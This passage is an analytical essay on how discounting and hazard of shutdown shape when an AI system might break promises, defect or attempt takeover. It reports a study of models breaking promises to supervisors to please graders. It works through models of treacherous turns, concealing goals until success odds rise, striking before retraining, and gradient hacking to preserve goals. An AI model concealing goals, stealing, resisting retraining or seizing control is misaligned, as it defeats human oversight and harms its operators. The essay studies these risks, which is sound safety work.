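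The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved more generally that if a group's members discount at different rates, any method of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences is time-inconsistent, unless it lets one member decide everything. The result applies to groups that combine utilities in the same way on every date. A group can keep to its plans by giving patient members more influence as time passes. In the example, the patient character's share would have to rise from 50% to 90% over the thirty days. The 100 would then be worth 50.3 on the day, and the mixture would cooperate.

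The result therefore depends largely on how a model combines its characters. If it draws one character at random for each decision, it will choose the 40 half the time, whether it decides thirty days ahead or on the day. Its choices will often contradict one another, but they will not drift towards defection as the date approaches. In Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish's 2009 model, which Fedus and colleagues describe as similar to their own, sub-agents with different exponential discount rates vote on each action. The group came close to hyperbolic discounting in a standard animal test. However, that test adjusts the delay to one reward until the subject is indifferent, so it does not show whether the group would abandon a plan as two dated rewards approached.

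Generating text seems closer to sampling a character than to averaging valuations. The opening of a conversation makes some characters more likely than others, and later text tends to fit that opening. A model that has already written several patient messages will probably write another, so the patient characters gain influence as the conversation continues, roughly as time consistency requires. A new conversation would start from the original mixture unless it included a record of the earlier one.

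### Uncertainty about being shut down

An agent may also discount a future reward because it might lose the reward while waiting, for example if its operators shut it down or replace it. The hazard is the chance of this loss per unit of time. If the hazard is a known constant λ, the probability that the agent can still collect after a time t is e^(−λt). An agent that discounts only for this risk will use that probability as its discount function, which is exponential with δ = e^(−λ).

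Fedus and colleagues set out an argument by the biologist Peter Sozou, published in 1998, about an agent that does not know the hazard. Suppose it starts with an exponential prior, so that the probability density it assigns to each possible hazard λ is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The average hazard under this prior is k, low hazards are the likeliest, and very high ones are possible. To find its overall chance of surviving for a time t, the agent averages e^(−λt) over the prior:

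S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic discount function. A different prior gives a different curve. For example, if the agent thinks every hazard between 0 and k is equally likely, its weights are (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). The discount rate falls with delay in both cases, because an agent that survives a long time was probably facing a low hazard all along.

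The same reasoning tells the agent what to do once some of that time has passed. Schultheis and colleagues work through the updating for a broader family of priors that includes this one. If the agent has survived for a time s, high hazards have become less credible, since they would probably have ended it by now. Multiplying the prior by the chance of surviving for that long, e^(−λs), gives a new density proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + s)). This is another exponential density, with an average hazard of k/(1 + ks). The agent's new weight for a reward at a further delay t is therefore

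1/(1 + kt/(1 + ks)).

The new weight equals S(s + t)/S(s), the original weight for that date divided by the original weight for the present date. All the new weights are the old ones divided by S(s), so the agent keeps to its plan. Its discount function is hyperbolic every day, but it becomes flatter the longer the agent survives.

An agent that starts each session with the old prior ignores the evidence from its own survival. The table compares this agent with one that updates on that evidence, using the running example, where k is 0.1 per day and the first decision comes thirty days before the chance to defect.

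| When the agent decides | Average hazard per day | Value of 40 | Value of 100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty days before | 0.1 | 10.0 | 16.7 | Cooperate |
| On the day, after updating | 0.025 | 40.0 | 66.7 | Cooperate |
| On the day, with the old prior | 0.1 | 40.0 | 33.3 | Defect |

The agent needs only a short memory to avoid the reversal. Once it accounts for about three and a half days of survival, the average hazard falls below 0.075 and the 100 is worth more than 40. A session already running for four days would cooperate, but one that began on the morning of the chance to defect would defect, unless it had information about how long the system had been operating.

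Many language models begin each conversation from the same parameters, with no memory of earlier ones beyond what their operators supply. If training had given such a model a fixed guess about its prospects of survival, it would start every session with that guess. Even if it knew the date, it would still have to revise the guess in light of having survived so far. That revision is sound only if the hazard is constant over time. For example, a system whose operators always leave it alone until an annual review learns nothing about the review by surviving until the day before.

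Evidence that training would instil such a guess is thin. Fedus and colleagues tested the idea in Pathworld, an environment where an agent chooses one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i, and each episode has its own unknown hazard, drawn from an exponential prior with k at 0.05. The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best agent with a single discount rate. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, most of the advantage disappeared, with errors of 0.235 and 0.266 respectively. In both cases the researchers had built hyperbolic discounting into the agent. The experiment therefore shows that this discounting suits the environment, but leaves open whether an agent would develop it unaided. The agent also makes only one decision per episode, at the start,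 so it has no later chance to break a plan.

Systems that expect to run indefinitely pose another difficulty. Schultheis and colleagues prove that weights of 1/(1 + kt) fall so slowly that a steady stream of reward has infinite value. An agent that compared two such streams would find both infinitely valuable. Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only tasks that end.

### Reward at the end of an episode

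The way training tasks end may shape how far ahead a system looks. An episode is one run through a training task, and the system receives its reward at the end. Nothing that happens after the episode affects that reward. A system trained this way might learn a fixed horizon at the end of the episode or a sliding one.

Training may not distinguish a fixed end date from a sliding horizon. Suppose the longest episode lasts 20 days, and one model has a fixed end date at the close of each episode while another has a sliding horizon of 20 days. During training, both always give full weight to all the remaining reward, so they take the same actions and earn the same scores. A model with a five-day sliding horizon would earn lower scores on long tasks because it would neglect their early stages. Reinforcement learning therefore puts pressure on a model to lengthen a sliding horizon that is too short,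 but not to replace it with a fixed end date.

The difference appears when the system works on something longer than its training tasks. In the running example, a sliding horizon of 20 days is short enough to make the system take the reward of 40. Real training episodes are often far shorter. A system that looked only a few hours ahead would give no weight to either reward for almost the whole month. Until then, nearer rewards would determine its behavior, and if those came from cooperating, it would look patient. Once the chance to defect came within its horizon, it would defect within hours.

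The details of the tasks could favour one kind of horizon over the other. Tasks with stated deadlines of varying length would make an end date easy to learn. If episodes instead ended at random, with the same probability at each step, expected reward would decline exponentially with delay. If that probability differed between tasks in ways the system could not see, the average decline would be hyperbolic, by Sozou's reasoning. A model that could read in its context how many steps it had already taken could then update its estimate of the probability and stay consistent.

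In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested what else this kind of training can select. They used versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. From invented documents, one copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

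In a version from late in the run, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task completed broke its promise 87% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty broke it 9% of the time. In an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences as training went on, while their responses to other authorities changed comparatively little. The researchers expect the tendency to grow with further training, because pleasing the grader scores well in many environments.

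A model that cares about a grader's verdict for its own sake has a natural end date at the moment of grading, which would make it time-consistent within an episode. But Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Such a model would look well past the end of the episode. Their experiments changed what the models believed about the grader but did not vary how far away the reward was, so they don't show the length or type of the models' horizons.

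Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that lead to equally high scores in training, and that there is no special reason to expect a model to end up with it rather than another. The essay also says it is far from certain that any of these motives will arise. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that arguments on the subject have so far been mostly qualitative. Researchers could apply such measurements to time horizons by training models on tasks of known length and then testing them on longer ones.

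If a model did treat each working session as an episode and care only about its grade, it could defect suddenly without changing its mind within any session. In a session a month before the chance to defect, both the 40 and the 100 would come after the session ends. The model gives them no weight, so it loses nothing it cares about by promising to wait for the 100. A month later, in a new session, the 40 is available but the 100 still comes after the session ends. The model now gives full weight to the 40 and none to the 100, so it breaks the promise. The weights it gives the two dates have gone from 0 and 0 to 1 and 0. No rescaling can turn the first pair into the second, so the model is time-inconsistent across sessions.

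## The case that capable systems will be time-consistent

A model that broke its promises from one session to the next would do badly at any job lasting more than a day, so its developers would have good reason to train this behavior out of it. People who expect capable systems to be time-consistent think this is one of several pressures toward consistency, another of which comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning.

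### What the Bellman recursion requires

The one-step shortcut that most reinforcement learning algorithms use to estimate value is called the Bellman recursion. Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, set out which discount functions allow it. Write D(s, t) for the weight that an agent gives, on date s, to a reward on date t. The recursion works only if

D(s, t) = D(s, u) × D(u, t) for every date u between s and t.

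Discounting a reward to an intermediate date, and then to the present, must give the same result as discounting it directly to the present.

The hyperbolic system in the running example, which can take 40 by defecting or wait twenty days longer for 100, fails this test. Thirty days before it can defect, it values the 100 at 16.7 if it discounts over the full fifty days at once. If it discounts in two steps, first back to the day it can defect and then back to the present, the 100 is worth 33.3 after the first step and only 8.3 after the second. The 40 is worth 10 either way. An algorithm that passed values back in these two steps would therefore rank defection first from the start, although the system's own weights rank cooperation first.

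Ko and Huh's condition is equivalent to the rescaling condition that Lattimore and Hutter proved necessary for time consistency. If we set s to 1 and rearrange, the weights used at any later date equal the original weights divided by a single number. An algorithm that relies on one Bellman recursion can therefore optimize only time-consistent objectives.

These objectives need not use exponential discounting, because weights may depend on the date as well as the delay. Ko and Huh show that the recursion still holds in that case, though the best action may also depend on the date. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives a version of the Bellman equations for any fixed sequence of weights by date whose sum is finite.

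Developers can also avoid the recursion. Ko and Huh's algorithm simulates whole futures and measures how a small change in the present situation would alter the total reward. It can therefore handle hyperbolic weights, and with them it searches for a plan that no later self would prefer to depart from. That plan corresponds to Skalse and Abate's sophisticated policy, so the agent in the running example would still defect.

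### How language-model training weights reward

Most reinforcement learning on language models makes little use of the Bellman recursion. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, reports that the dominant methods score complete responses and do not train a separate network to estimate the value of each step. A method that adds up rewards directly could weight them in any way, including hyperbolically. The Bellman argument, taken literally, therefore has little bearing on these models.

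The choice of discount factor makes their training objective time-consistent. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all training frameworks set δ to 1, so a reward counts the same wherever it falls in the episode. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is to avoid penalizing long answers. If δ were 0.99 per token (a token is a word or part of a word), a reward at the end of a thousand-token answer would, when valued from the first token, count for less than one twenty-thousandth of its full value.

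An undiscounted episode gives equal weight to all rewards before a fixed end date, and an agent that adopted this weighting would be completely patient until that date. If the rewards of 40 and 100 both fell within one episode, training would favour waiting for the 100.

Experiments suggest that models do better on long tasks when later rewards count as much as immediate ones in training. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes to carry out requests across several apps, such as moving one alarm and switching off the others. After each turn, software checked how much of the request was complete, and the model earned reward for any progress. Training without discounting gave better results at all three sizes. With discounting, the models finished in fewer turns but failed more of the hard tasks.

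Discounting can help when finishing quickly does no harm. In *GEM* (2025), a small model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Lower values of δ led it towards the fewest possible turns, which it could reach only by halving the range each time. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that models trained with discounting could match the accuracy of undiscounted ones with shorter answers. That comparison used the discounted setting that gave the shortest answers without losing accuracy in training, so it shows only that at least one setting works.

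None of this would produce reversals, because a constant δ below 1 favors earlier rewards but keeps the objective time-consistent. Using two constants at once can produce them. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes training runs with one discount factor for correct answers and another for a penalty on repetition, both measured from the current token. Suppose an agent discounts one kind of reward by 10% a day and another by 3%, and must choose between 60 of the first kind on some day and 100 of the second kind twenty days later. Thirty days before the first reward is available, the two are worth 2.5 and 21.8, so the agent plans to wait. When that day comes, they are worth 60 and 54.4, so it reverses its preference and takes the 60, even though it discounts each reward exponentially.

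The larger gap in the argument is that the discount factor determines which behaviour training reinforces, but the model may end up with different preferences that happened to score well. The factor also applies per token or turn, rather than per day. A model that waits overnight for a program to finish may use no tokens in that time, so training need not teach it how to value outcomes delayed by a night. The standard setup is good evidence that models will stick to a plan within a task of familiar length. For longer delays, the case for consistency has to rest on the harm that inconsistency does to the agent.

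### What an inconsistent agent loses

Suppose the 40 and the 100 are payments, and the hyperbolic system holds a ticket for the 40. Thirty days before that payment is due, a trader offers to swap the ticket for one that pays the 100, charging a fee of 6. The system values the two tickets at 10 and 16.7, so it accepts. On the day the 40 is due, the trader offers to swap them back for another 6. The system now values the 40 minus the fee at 34 and the 100 at 33.3, so it accepts again. It ends up with its original ticket, having paid 12 in fees.

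*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that systems able to improve themselves would try to remove faults like time-inconsistent discounting. They would work out what their goals were, express them as a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a numerical score) and try to act like the rational agents of economic theory. A talk on the same argument, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), uses the example of a chess program that also has the goal of playing checkers. Before it acts, the program must decide how much each game matters, which a utility function would settle. A system that weighed this month against next month would similarly need a settled rule.

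Omohundro's argument relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. As *AI prediction case study 5* summarizes it, other agents or the environment can exploit any decision process that is not equivalent to maximizing expected utility. The paper accepts this but denies that it shows an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer. It notes that Omohundro concedes real agents can be only approximately rational, and it cites people who do not want to improve themselves in this way as evidence against a universal drive.

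A more specific problem with using exploitability against inconsistent discounting is that the trader's scheme works on a naive system but not on a sophisticated one. A sophisticated system would foresee the second swap and know that the 100 ticket would bring it only 34 on the day, which is worth 8.5 thirty days ahead. Since the 40 ticket is worth 10 at that point, it would refuse the first swap. It would pay the trader nothing, but it would also never get the 100. Exploitation thus gives a system a reason to predict its own reversals, and a system that can predict them may be able to keep its inconsistent preferences without being easy to exploit.

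Miller and Yampolskiy go further and deny that inconsistent discounting is irrational in the economic sense. In economics, a rational agent chooses what it most prefers, and its preferences are complete (it can compare any two options) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). The hyperbolic system meets this definition on each day. Miller and Yampolskiy compare its position to that of two people who disagree, and they quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's description of a person's history as "a succession of separate selves".

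This defence is correct about the definition of irrationality, but a system that foresees its own defection still has a motive to prevent it, whatever we call its preferences.

Selection could make a system time-consistent even if the system never reasons about its own discounting. Training already penalizes dropping a task when the score depends on finishing it, and customers will tend to avoid products that abandon their projects. But these pressures only act on failures that someone observes. A time-inconsistent system that has worked reliably for months, but has not yet had an opportunity worth defecting for, has the same record as a consistent one, so neither training nor the market can select against it.

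### How a system could repair itself

Miller and Yampolskiy describe the repair for a system whose weight for a reward t days away is 1/(1 + t). The system rewrites this as

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of days since it made the change.

A reward due 50 days after the change has a weight of 1/51 at the moment of the change, when t is 50 and m is 0. Thirty days later, t has fallen to 20 and m has risen to 30, so the weight is still 1/51. Each day t falls by one and m rises by one, so the weight of any given date stays the same. The steep part of the curve stays at the date of the change instead of moving forward with the system, so the system's preferences between dated rewards cannot reverse.

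With the running example's k of 0.1, the repaired weight is 1/(1 + 0.1(t + m)). If the system makes the change thirty days before its chance to defect, on the day itself the 40 is still worth 10 and the 100 is still worth 16.7, so it cooperates. If we rescale the weights so that the present counts as 1, the values become 40 and 66.7. The agent that learned from its own survival has the same values, because the two formulas have the same form.

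The repair locks in the preferences the system has when it makes the change, so its timing can determine whether the system cooperates. The hyperbolic system favours cooperation until about three days before the chance to defect. If it made the change the day before, it would fix the value of the 40 at 36.4 and the value of the 100 at 32.3, and would then defect without any later change in its preferences. The beta-delta system described earlier could make the change the day before and still cooperate, because β reduces both rewards by the same proportion at that point and freezing the weights preserves this.

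A repaired hyperbolic system also becomes more patient over time. A year after the change, a twenty-day wait removes only about 5% of a reward's value. If the system then had to choose between gaining 40 immediately and 100 twenty days later, it would value the 100 at 94.9 and wait. Early repair would therefore make sudden defection for a small gain much less likely, but it would also make a misaligned system better at carrying out its own long plans.

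Repair removes reversals but not impatience. An exponential system that prefers the 40 at every distance has nothing to repair, because its later self will do what it now wants. The same is true of any system that cares only about immediate results, since becoming more patient would mean giving up some of those results.

Omohundro expected most systems to protect their utility functions from change, but he allowed exceptions where a change would improve how others behave. For example, a system that other agents could blackmail might gain by making itself visibly dislike paying. Miller and Yampolskiy apply this exception to time by treating the system's later selves as the other agents. If the system keeps the formula 1/(1 + t), its later selves will overturn its present ranking, so it has to rewrite the formula to protect that ranking.

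### Why a trained network might not make the change

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why a system might leave its preferences inconsistent, at least for a time. They wrote about artificial general intelligence in the abstract, and some of the reasons apply to trained networks much better than others.

A system may be unable to make the change, perhaps because its creators prevented it. A language model in use normally cannot alter its own parameters. Even with access to them, it would not find a line of code containing 1/(1 + t), because its patience, if it has a stable level of patience, results from many parameters that also affect other behaviour. A model that helped to train its successor could make the change more easily, by adding examples of the desired choices to the training data.

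The change also requires a reliable measure of elapsed time. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that clocks run at different rates near a black hole or close to the speed of light, so a system that expected to travel might not know which clock should set m. It might even change its travel plans to alter how much time passed for it. A network in a data centre can face a simpler version of this problem. If it starts each session without knowing how long ago the change took place, it can't compute m. If it then assumes that m is 0, the steep part of its discount curve starts at the present again in every session.

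A system might be able to make itself time-consistent but not want to. It could dislike modifying itself, or the trait that makes it inconsistent could be closely tied to something it values. Miller and Yampolskiy compare this with a person who wants to marry someone very charitable but is annoyed when charitable people put strangers before their family. Getting rid of the annoyance might mean becoming someone who doesn't mind neglect. A trained model could plausibly be reluctant to change, especially if its developers have trained it not to tamper with itself.

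The system might also postpone the change until people can no longer control it, to avoid revealing that it can rewrite itself. This applies only to a system that is already hiding its intentions. Waiting is also risky for the system, because it keeps its time-inconsistent preferences in the meantime. If the chance to defect came before the change, the hyperbolic system would take the 40 and might give itself away.

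Miller and Yampolskiy's remaining objection to immediate repair is that it takes time. They imagine a system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of self-improvement. Because the universe is expanding, a delay of even a few nanoseconds puts some resources out of reach forever, so the system might prefer to collect them before repairing itself. For a trained network, the relevant obstacle is the effort the repair takes, which can lead the system to procrastinate. Suppose this effort counts as a loss of 5. Thirty days before the chance to defect, securing cooperation is worth 6.7, so the repair is worthwhile. But the same effort tomorrow counts as a loss of only 4.5 today, so the system would rather wait a day. If it is sophisticated, it will put off the repair until about eleven days before the chance to defect, the last day on which securing cooperation is worth more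 than 5 to it.

A naive system would not try to repair its inconsistency, because it expects to cooperate anyway and sees nothing to fix. Miller and Yampolskiy leave this obstacle out of their list because they assume that an inconsistent agent knows its future self will disagree with it. That assumption is doubtful for a trained network, which would have to know how its own preferences change over delays it may never have experienced. Current models also cannot edit their own parameters, and together these obstacles make deliberate self-repair unlikely, though later models may differ.

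### Binding one's later self

Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that a system may not need to change its preferences, because it could control its later self in other ways. It could leave its later self only one course of action, reduce that self's intelligence or resources, or corrupt the information it receives. The later self would then know what the earlier one had wanted and that the earlier one had been better placed to judge, so it might follow the old plan for fear of making a worse mistake alone. They point out that this fails if the later self could face too many kinds of situation for the earlier one to cover with instructions in advance, and that a less intelligent self may make poor decisions in general.

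A language-model agent could prevent its own defection without changing its parameters, either by asking its operators to withdraw the access that makes defection possible or by handing the decision to another program. A note to itself would be weaker. If the note recorded the date and the earlier valuations, it would give a repaired system the information it needs, but an unrepaired system could read and understand it and still prefer the 40. Asking the operators for help also has a drawback, because it reveals that the system expects to defect.

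Commitment can work against people too. If the system with a 25-day sliding horizon foresaw that it would later cooperate instead of defecting as planned, it would have a reason to bind itself to defect, for instance by starting a process it could not later stop. Both binding and repair carry out the preferences of whichever self acts first, and those preferences need not favour cooperation.

### Whether a dangerous system must be rational about itself

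Another argument for consistency is that taking control from people would probably require a system to plan over a long period, conceal what it was doing and give up many small gains along the way. A system that kept changing its mind would fail. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes a similar assumption in its definitions. It counts a system as attempting takeover only if the system chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over, and it assumes that the choice is rational from the system's point of view. This definition is reasonable, but it excludes irrational attempts without showing that they are rare.

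Some people who study AI takeover defend the stronger claim that such attempts will be rare among systems with a real chance, even one as low as 5%, of permanently disempowering humanity. They expect less capable systems to do reckless things, but they expect systems this capable to think and behave quite rationally overall.

Others accept this for the system's understanding of the world but doubt that it extends to how the system deals with its own values and its future selves, because training may not have selected for competence in that area and general competence may not carry over to it. They expect some of the first systems capable of takeover to act too early and others to wait too long, but they think that assuming rationality will give better predictions as systems become more powerful.

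AI systems often have uneven abilities. *The Problem*, an essay that takes the dangers of AI seriously, predicts that weak AI systems will combine subhuman and superhuman skills, and that only strong ones will fall well outside the human range. People are uneven too, since half of Halevy's economics students were time-inconsistent.

How much the disagreement matters depends on what the system is trying to do. A plan that takes months and yields nothing until the end requires a system that can stick to it, so a system that kept postponing the start would never become a threat by that route. Taking a gain within reach, such as money in an account the system manages, may require an hour of competent work and no self-control. The argument from danger therefore gives good grounds to expect consistency in a system that carries out a long campaign against human control, but much weaker grounds to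 expect it in one that does limited but serious damage in an afternoon.

Training may not have selected for competence with future selves so far, but that could also change. If training tasks come to last for weeks, a model will have to leave usable notes, resume its own plans and resist abandoning them for quick results, and reinforcement learning will reward it for doing so. The model would then learn to keep to its plans at work. This habit would be less likely to carry over to a choice between the work and a large gain at people's expense, because developers would seldom put a real choice of that kind into a training task.

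## The case that sudden defection needs no change of preference

An agent that always keeps to its plans will still defect if it planned to, as the exponential system that discounts at 5% a day does when it gets the chance. Such an agent may also cooperate when it could defect immediately, because the gain from defecting is still growing.

### When to stop waiting

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, reduce decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning to a single rule. Let R(τ) be the size of a reward collected at time τ, and let G(τ) be the weight that the agent's discount function gives to that time. The reward's present value is R(τ) × G(τ). Waiting raises this value as long as R's percentage growth rate exceeds the discount rate, which is the percentage rate at which G falls. The agent should therefore wait until the reward's growth slows to the discount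 rate, and then collect.

Their simplest example is a reward that grows by the same amount in each unit of time. Suppose an AI system manages an account that it can empty on any day, and the balance starts at zero and rises by 1 a day. On day τ the balance is τ, so its daily growth rate is 1/τ, or 10% on day 10, 5% on day 20 and 4% on day 25. A system with a constant discount rate of 5% a day will empty the account on day 20.

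| Day of the theft | Balance | Value on day 5 | Value on day 15 | Value on day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 9.1 | 15.0 | – |
| 20 | 20 | 9.4 | 15.6 | 20.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 9.2 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 8.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |

Day 20 is the best day in every column. The system has the same plan on day 5 as on day 15 and carries it out, but its operators see almost three weeks of honest work followed by a theft.

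Someone who watched its choices might still think it had become impatient. On day 15, the system prefers to wait five days, because the balance will be 1.33 times as large and an increase to 1.28 times is enough to offset five days of discounting. On day 20, it refuses to wait another five, because the balance would be only 1.25 times as large. Tannira and Bettencourt describe this kind of switch as a preference reversal, but the system is comparing a different pair of rewards each time. It prefers the balance on day 20 to the balance on day 25 whenever it compares those two.

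Greater patience would delay the theft but not prevent it. At a discount rate of 1% a day, the system would wait until day 100 and take five times as much. How the balance grows matters more. If it grew by a constant percentage each day, the system would empty the account at once when that percentage was below its discount rate, and never when it was above. A consistent agent will wait and then steal only if the percentage growth slows or its discount rate rises.

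### Slower growth looks like faster discounting

Since the rule depends only on the difference between the two rates, Tannira and Bettencourt conclude that slower growth of a reward is "observationally equivalent" to faster discounting. A hypothetical second system has a similar account but a discount rate of only 2% a day. The bank's fraud checks are improving, so the share of the balance that the system could keep shrinks by 3% a day. The reward therefore grows at a rate of 1/τ − 0.03, which falls to 2% on day 20. This system steals on the same day as the first, even though it is more patient.

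Uncertainty can have the same effect. If a reward grows at an average rate g but fluctuates with volatility σ, an agent with risk aversion η treats the growth rate as g − ησ²/2. A risk-averse agent will therefore act earlier than a risk-neutral one, and may look impatient even if it does not discount.

The discount rate is a sum of several parts. Tannira and Bettencourt distinguish impatience, the hazard of losing the reward, and changes in the standard that gives the reward its value, such as inflation. A system with 2% impatience and a 3% hazard would wait just as long as one with 5% impatience and no hazard. They suggest that combining these parts may partly explain why discount rates measured in laboratories predict behaviour elsewhere so poorly, and recommend measuring reward growth and hazard separately.

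The date of a defection is therefore weak evidence of how patient the system is. But the two systems defect on the same day only while their circumstances don't change. If the fraud checks stopped improving, the patient system would wait until day 50, while the impatient one, which never faced those checks, would still steal on day 20.

### A takeover that happens at once or never

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that could take control from people. At each step, the AI gains 1 by carrying on with its task, and people then shut it down with probability p. The AI can instead take over. It then pays a cost C and forgoes that step's reward, but collects 1 at every later step with no risk of shutdown. If δ is its discount factor per step, the two courses are worth

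cooperation: 1/(1 − δ(1 − p))

takeover: δ/(1 − δ) − C.

With a discount factor δ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth 1/(1 − 0.9801), or 50.25, and takeover is worth 99 − C, where C is the reward lost by taking over. Takeover is worth more than cooperation if C is less than 48.75, which is nearly fifty steps' worth of reward.

Patience encourages defection in this model. With δ at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, the AI will give up no more than 3.74 to take over. With δ at 0.5 and a 50% chance, it would not take over even if it had to give up nothing. In the running example, impatience encourages defection because defection brings the earlier reward. In Saklakov's model, impatience discourages takeover because the AI gives something up at the start and benefits later. Present bias would discourage it too. If the AI had a β of 0.45, like the beta-delta system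 described earlier, the most it would give up for a takeover would fall from 48.75 to 21.4. An argument that present bias leads AI systems to take small gains therefore does not apply to attempts to seize control.

Saklakov also shows that the AI has no reason to delay. Suppose it plans to cooperate for n steps and then take over. With the same figures, the plan is worth

(1 − q^n) × 50.25 + q^n × (99 − C),

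where q is 0.9801, the discount factor multiplied by the chance of surviving a step. This is a weighted average of cooperating forever and taking over immediately, and a longer delay only moves weight from takeover to cooperation. If a takeover costs 20, for example, it is worth 79 immediately but 73.8 as a plan for ten steps' time. The AI should act at once if takeover is worth more than cooperation, and otherwise never. After a thousand steps, a surviving AI faces exactly the same figures as it did at the start.

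If such an AI defects late, something must have changed. Suppose a takeover costs 60, which makes it worth only 39, so the AI cooperates. The AI would switch to defecting if the cost fell below 48.75, perhaps because someone gave it access to more computers. It would also switch if the chance of shutdown rose permanently from 1% to 1.6% per step, or if its discount factor rose from 0.99 to slightly above 0.991. Only the rise in the discount factor is a change of preference, and it makes the AI more patient.

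The chance of shutdown could rise if people became suspicious. Saklakov argues that if an AI would lose nothing by taking over, and both sides know it, rational people would try to shut it down first. An AI that expected this would have even more reason to take over. The calculation above omits this feedback because it holds the chance of shutdown fixed.

Saklakov's conclusion that a misaligned AI will almost always have an incentive to remove human control depends on assumptions that favor takeover. The model assumes that every attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the AI with a δ of 0.99 would need about a 51% chance of success to try a takeover even if the attempt itself subtracted nothing from its total reward, and about 71% if it subtracted 20. The model also assumes that the AI can earn as much reward without people as with them. If losing their help halved its reward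 per step, a takeover would be worth at most 49.5, and the AI would do better to cooperate.

### Waiting for better odds

In a footnote, Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the chance of success or lowered the cost. As a small extension of the model, suppose the chance of success starts at zero and rises by half a percentage point per step, a failed attempt ends in shutdown, and the takeover has no other cost. An attempt at step n is then worth 99 × 0.005n, or 0.495n. Cooperating for one more step and then trying is worth 1 + 0.9801 × 0.495(n + 1).

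This AI discounts exponentially, faces a constant hazard and has preferences that never change. It cooperates for about 150 steps and then defects, because waiting is worth more than defecting until step 151, when the chance of success is about 75%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). While an AI is weak, it has reason to behave well whatever its goals are, because people would modify or shut down a system that misbehaved. Once the AI is strong enough to defeat them, that reason disappears, and it may strike without warning. Friendly and hostile systems would both behave well while weak, so good behaviour at that stage is poor evidence of good goals.

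Bostrom also described a version that requires no deliberate deception. An AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy may at first find that being helpful works best. When it becomes more capable, it may discover that it can achieve the same goal better by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

To defect deliberately, a consistent system must have a goal that conflicts with its developers' wishes, understand that revealing the goal would work against it, and conceal the goal through every test. The hyperbolic system needs none of this, because for most of the month it actually prefers to cooperate. If researchers could reliably read an AI's plans, they could tell the two apart a month ahead, because the consistent system would already be planning to defect while the hyperbolic one would be planning to cooperate.

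### Replacement as a reason to hurry

Waiting for better odds is worthwhile only if the AI, or another system with the same goal, will still be there to use them. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI that is still in training and hides its goal to take over later. Further training might change the goal, even by accident. Developers might apply new alignment techniques or abandon the model for a better one. For the AI, any of these could be as bad as a shutdown.

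The post proposes that the AI would weigh "goal decay", the rate at which it expects its goal to change, against the rate at which its chance of success improves. Comparing the two gives a best time to act, much as Tannira and Bettencourt's rule does. Expected replacement therefore works like a discount rate, even for an AI with no impatience of its own. In the extended version of Saklakov's model, a higher hazard makes the AI act earlier and with worse odds:

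| Hazard per step | Step at which the AI strikes | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Chance that the AI lasts that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 151 | 75% | 22% |
| 2% | 101 | 50% | 13% |
| 5% | 50 | 25% | 8% |

The post concludes that the first takeover attempt may come from a weaker system than people expect, and may be easier to defeat. Frequent retraining could then help by removing many misaligned systems before they act and pushing the rest to act before they are ready. The post raises but does not answer the question of how people could prevent a better attempt after a failed one.

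The pressure on the AI depends on whether it can protect its goal from training. An AI that understands its own training might be able to steer it so that its goal survives, which researchers call gradient hacking. If AI systems learn to do that before they are capable of a takeover, retraining gives them no reason to rush one. The post argues that the first system capable of a takeover might not have this skill. Even if it did, it would still face other risks, such as the cancellation of the whole project. The post suggests that this risk is smaller than the risk from training, but the AI could do less about it.

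An AI might also accept a successor with a slightly different goal as good enough, although a long series of such changes can add up to one it would have rejected at the start. Readers of the post raised other objections. One doubted that AI systems will have fixed goals they want to preserve. Another pointed out that a system with little time left could trade with people, seek legal rights or argue openly for its values, all less risky than attempting a takeover that would probably fail.

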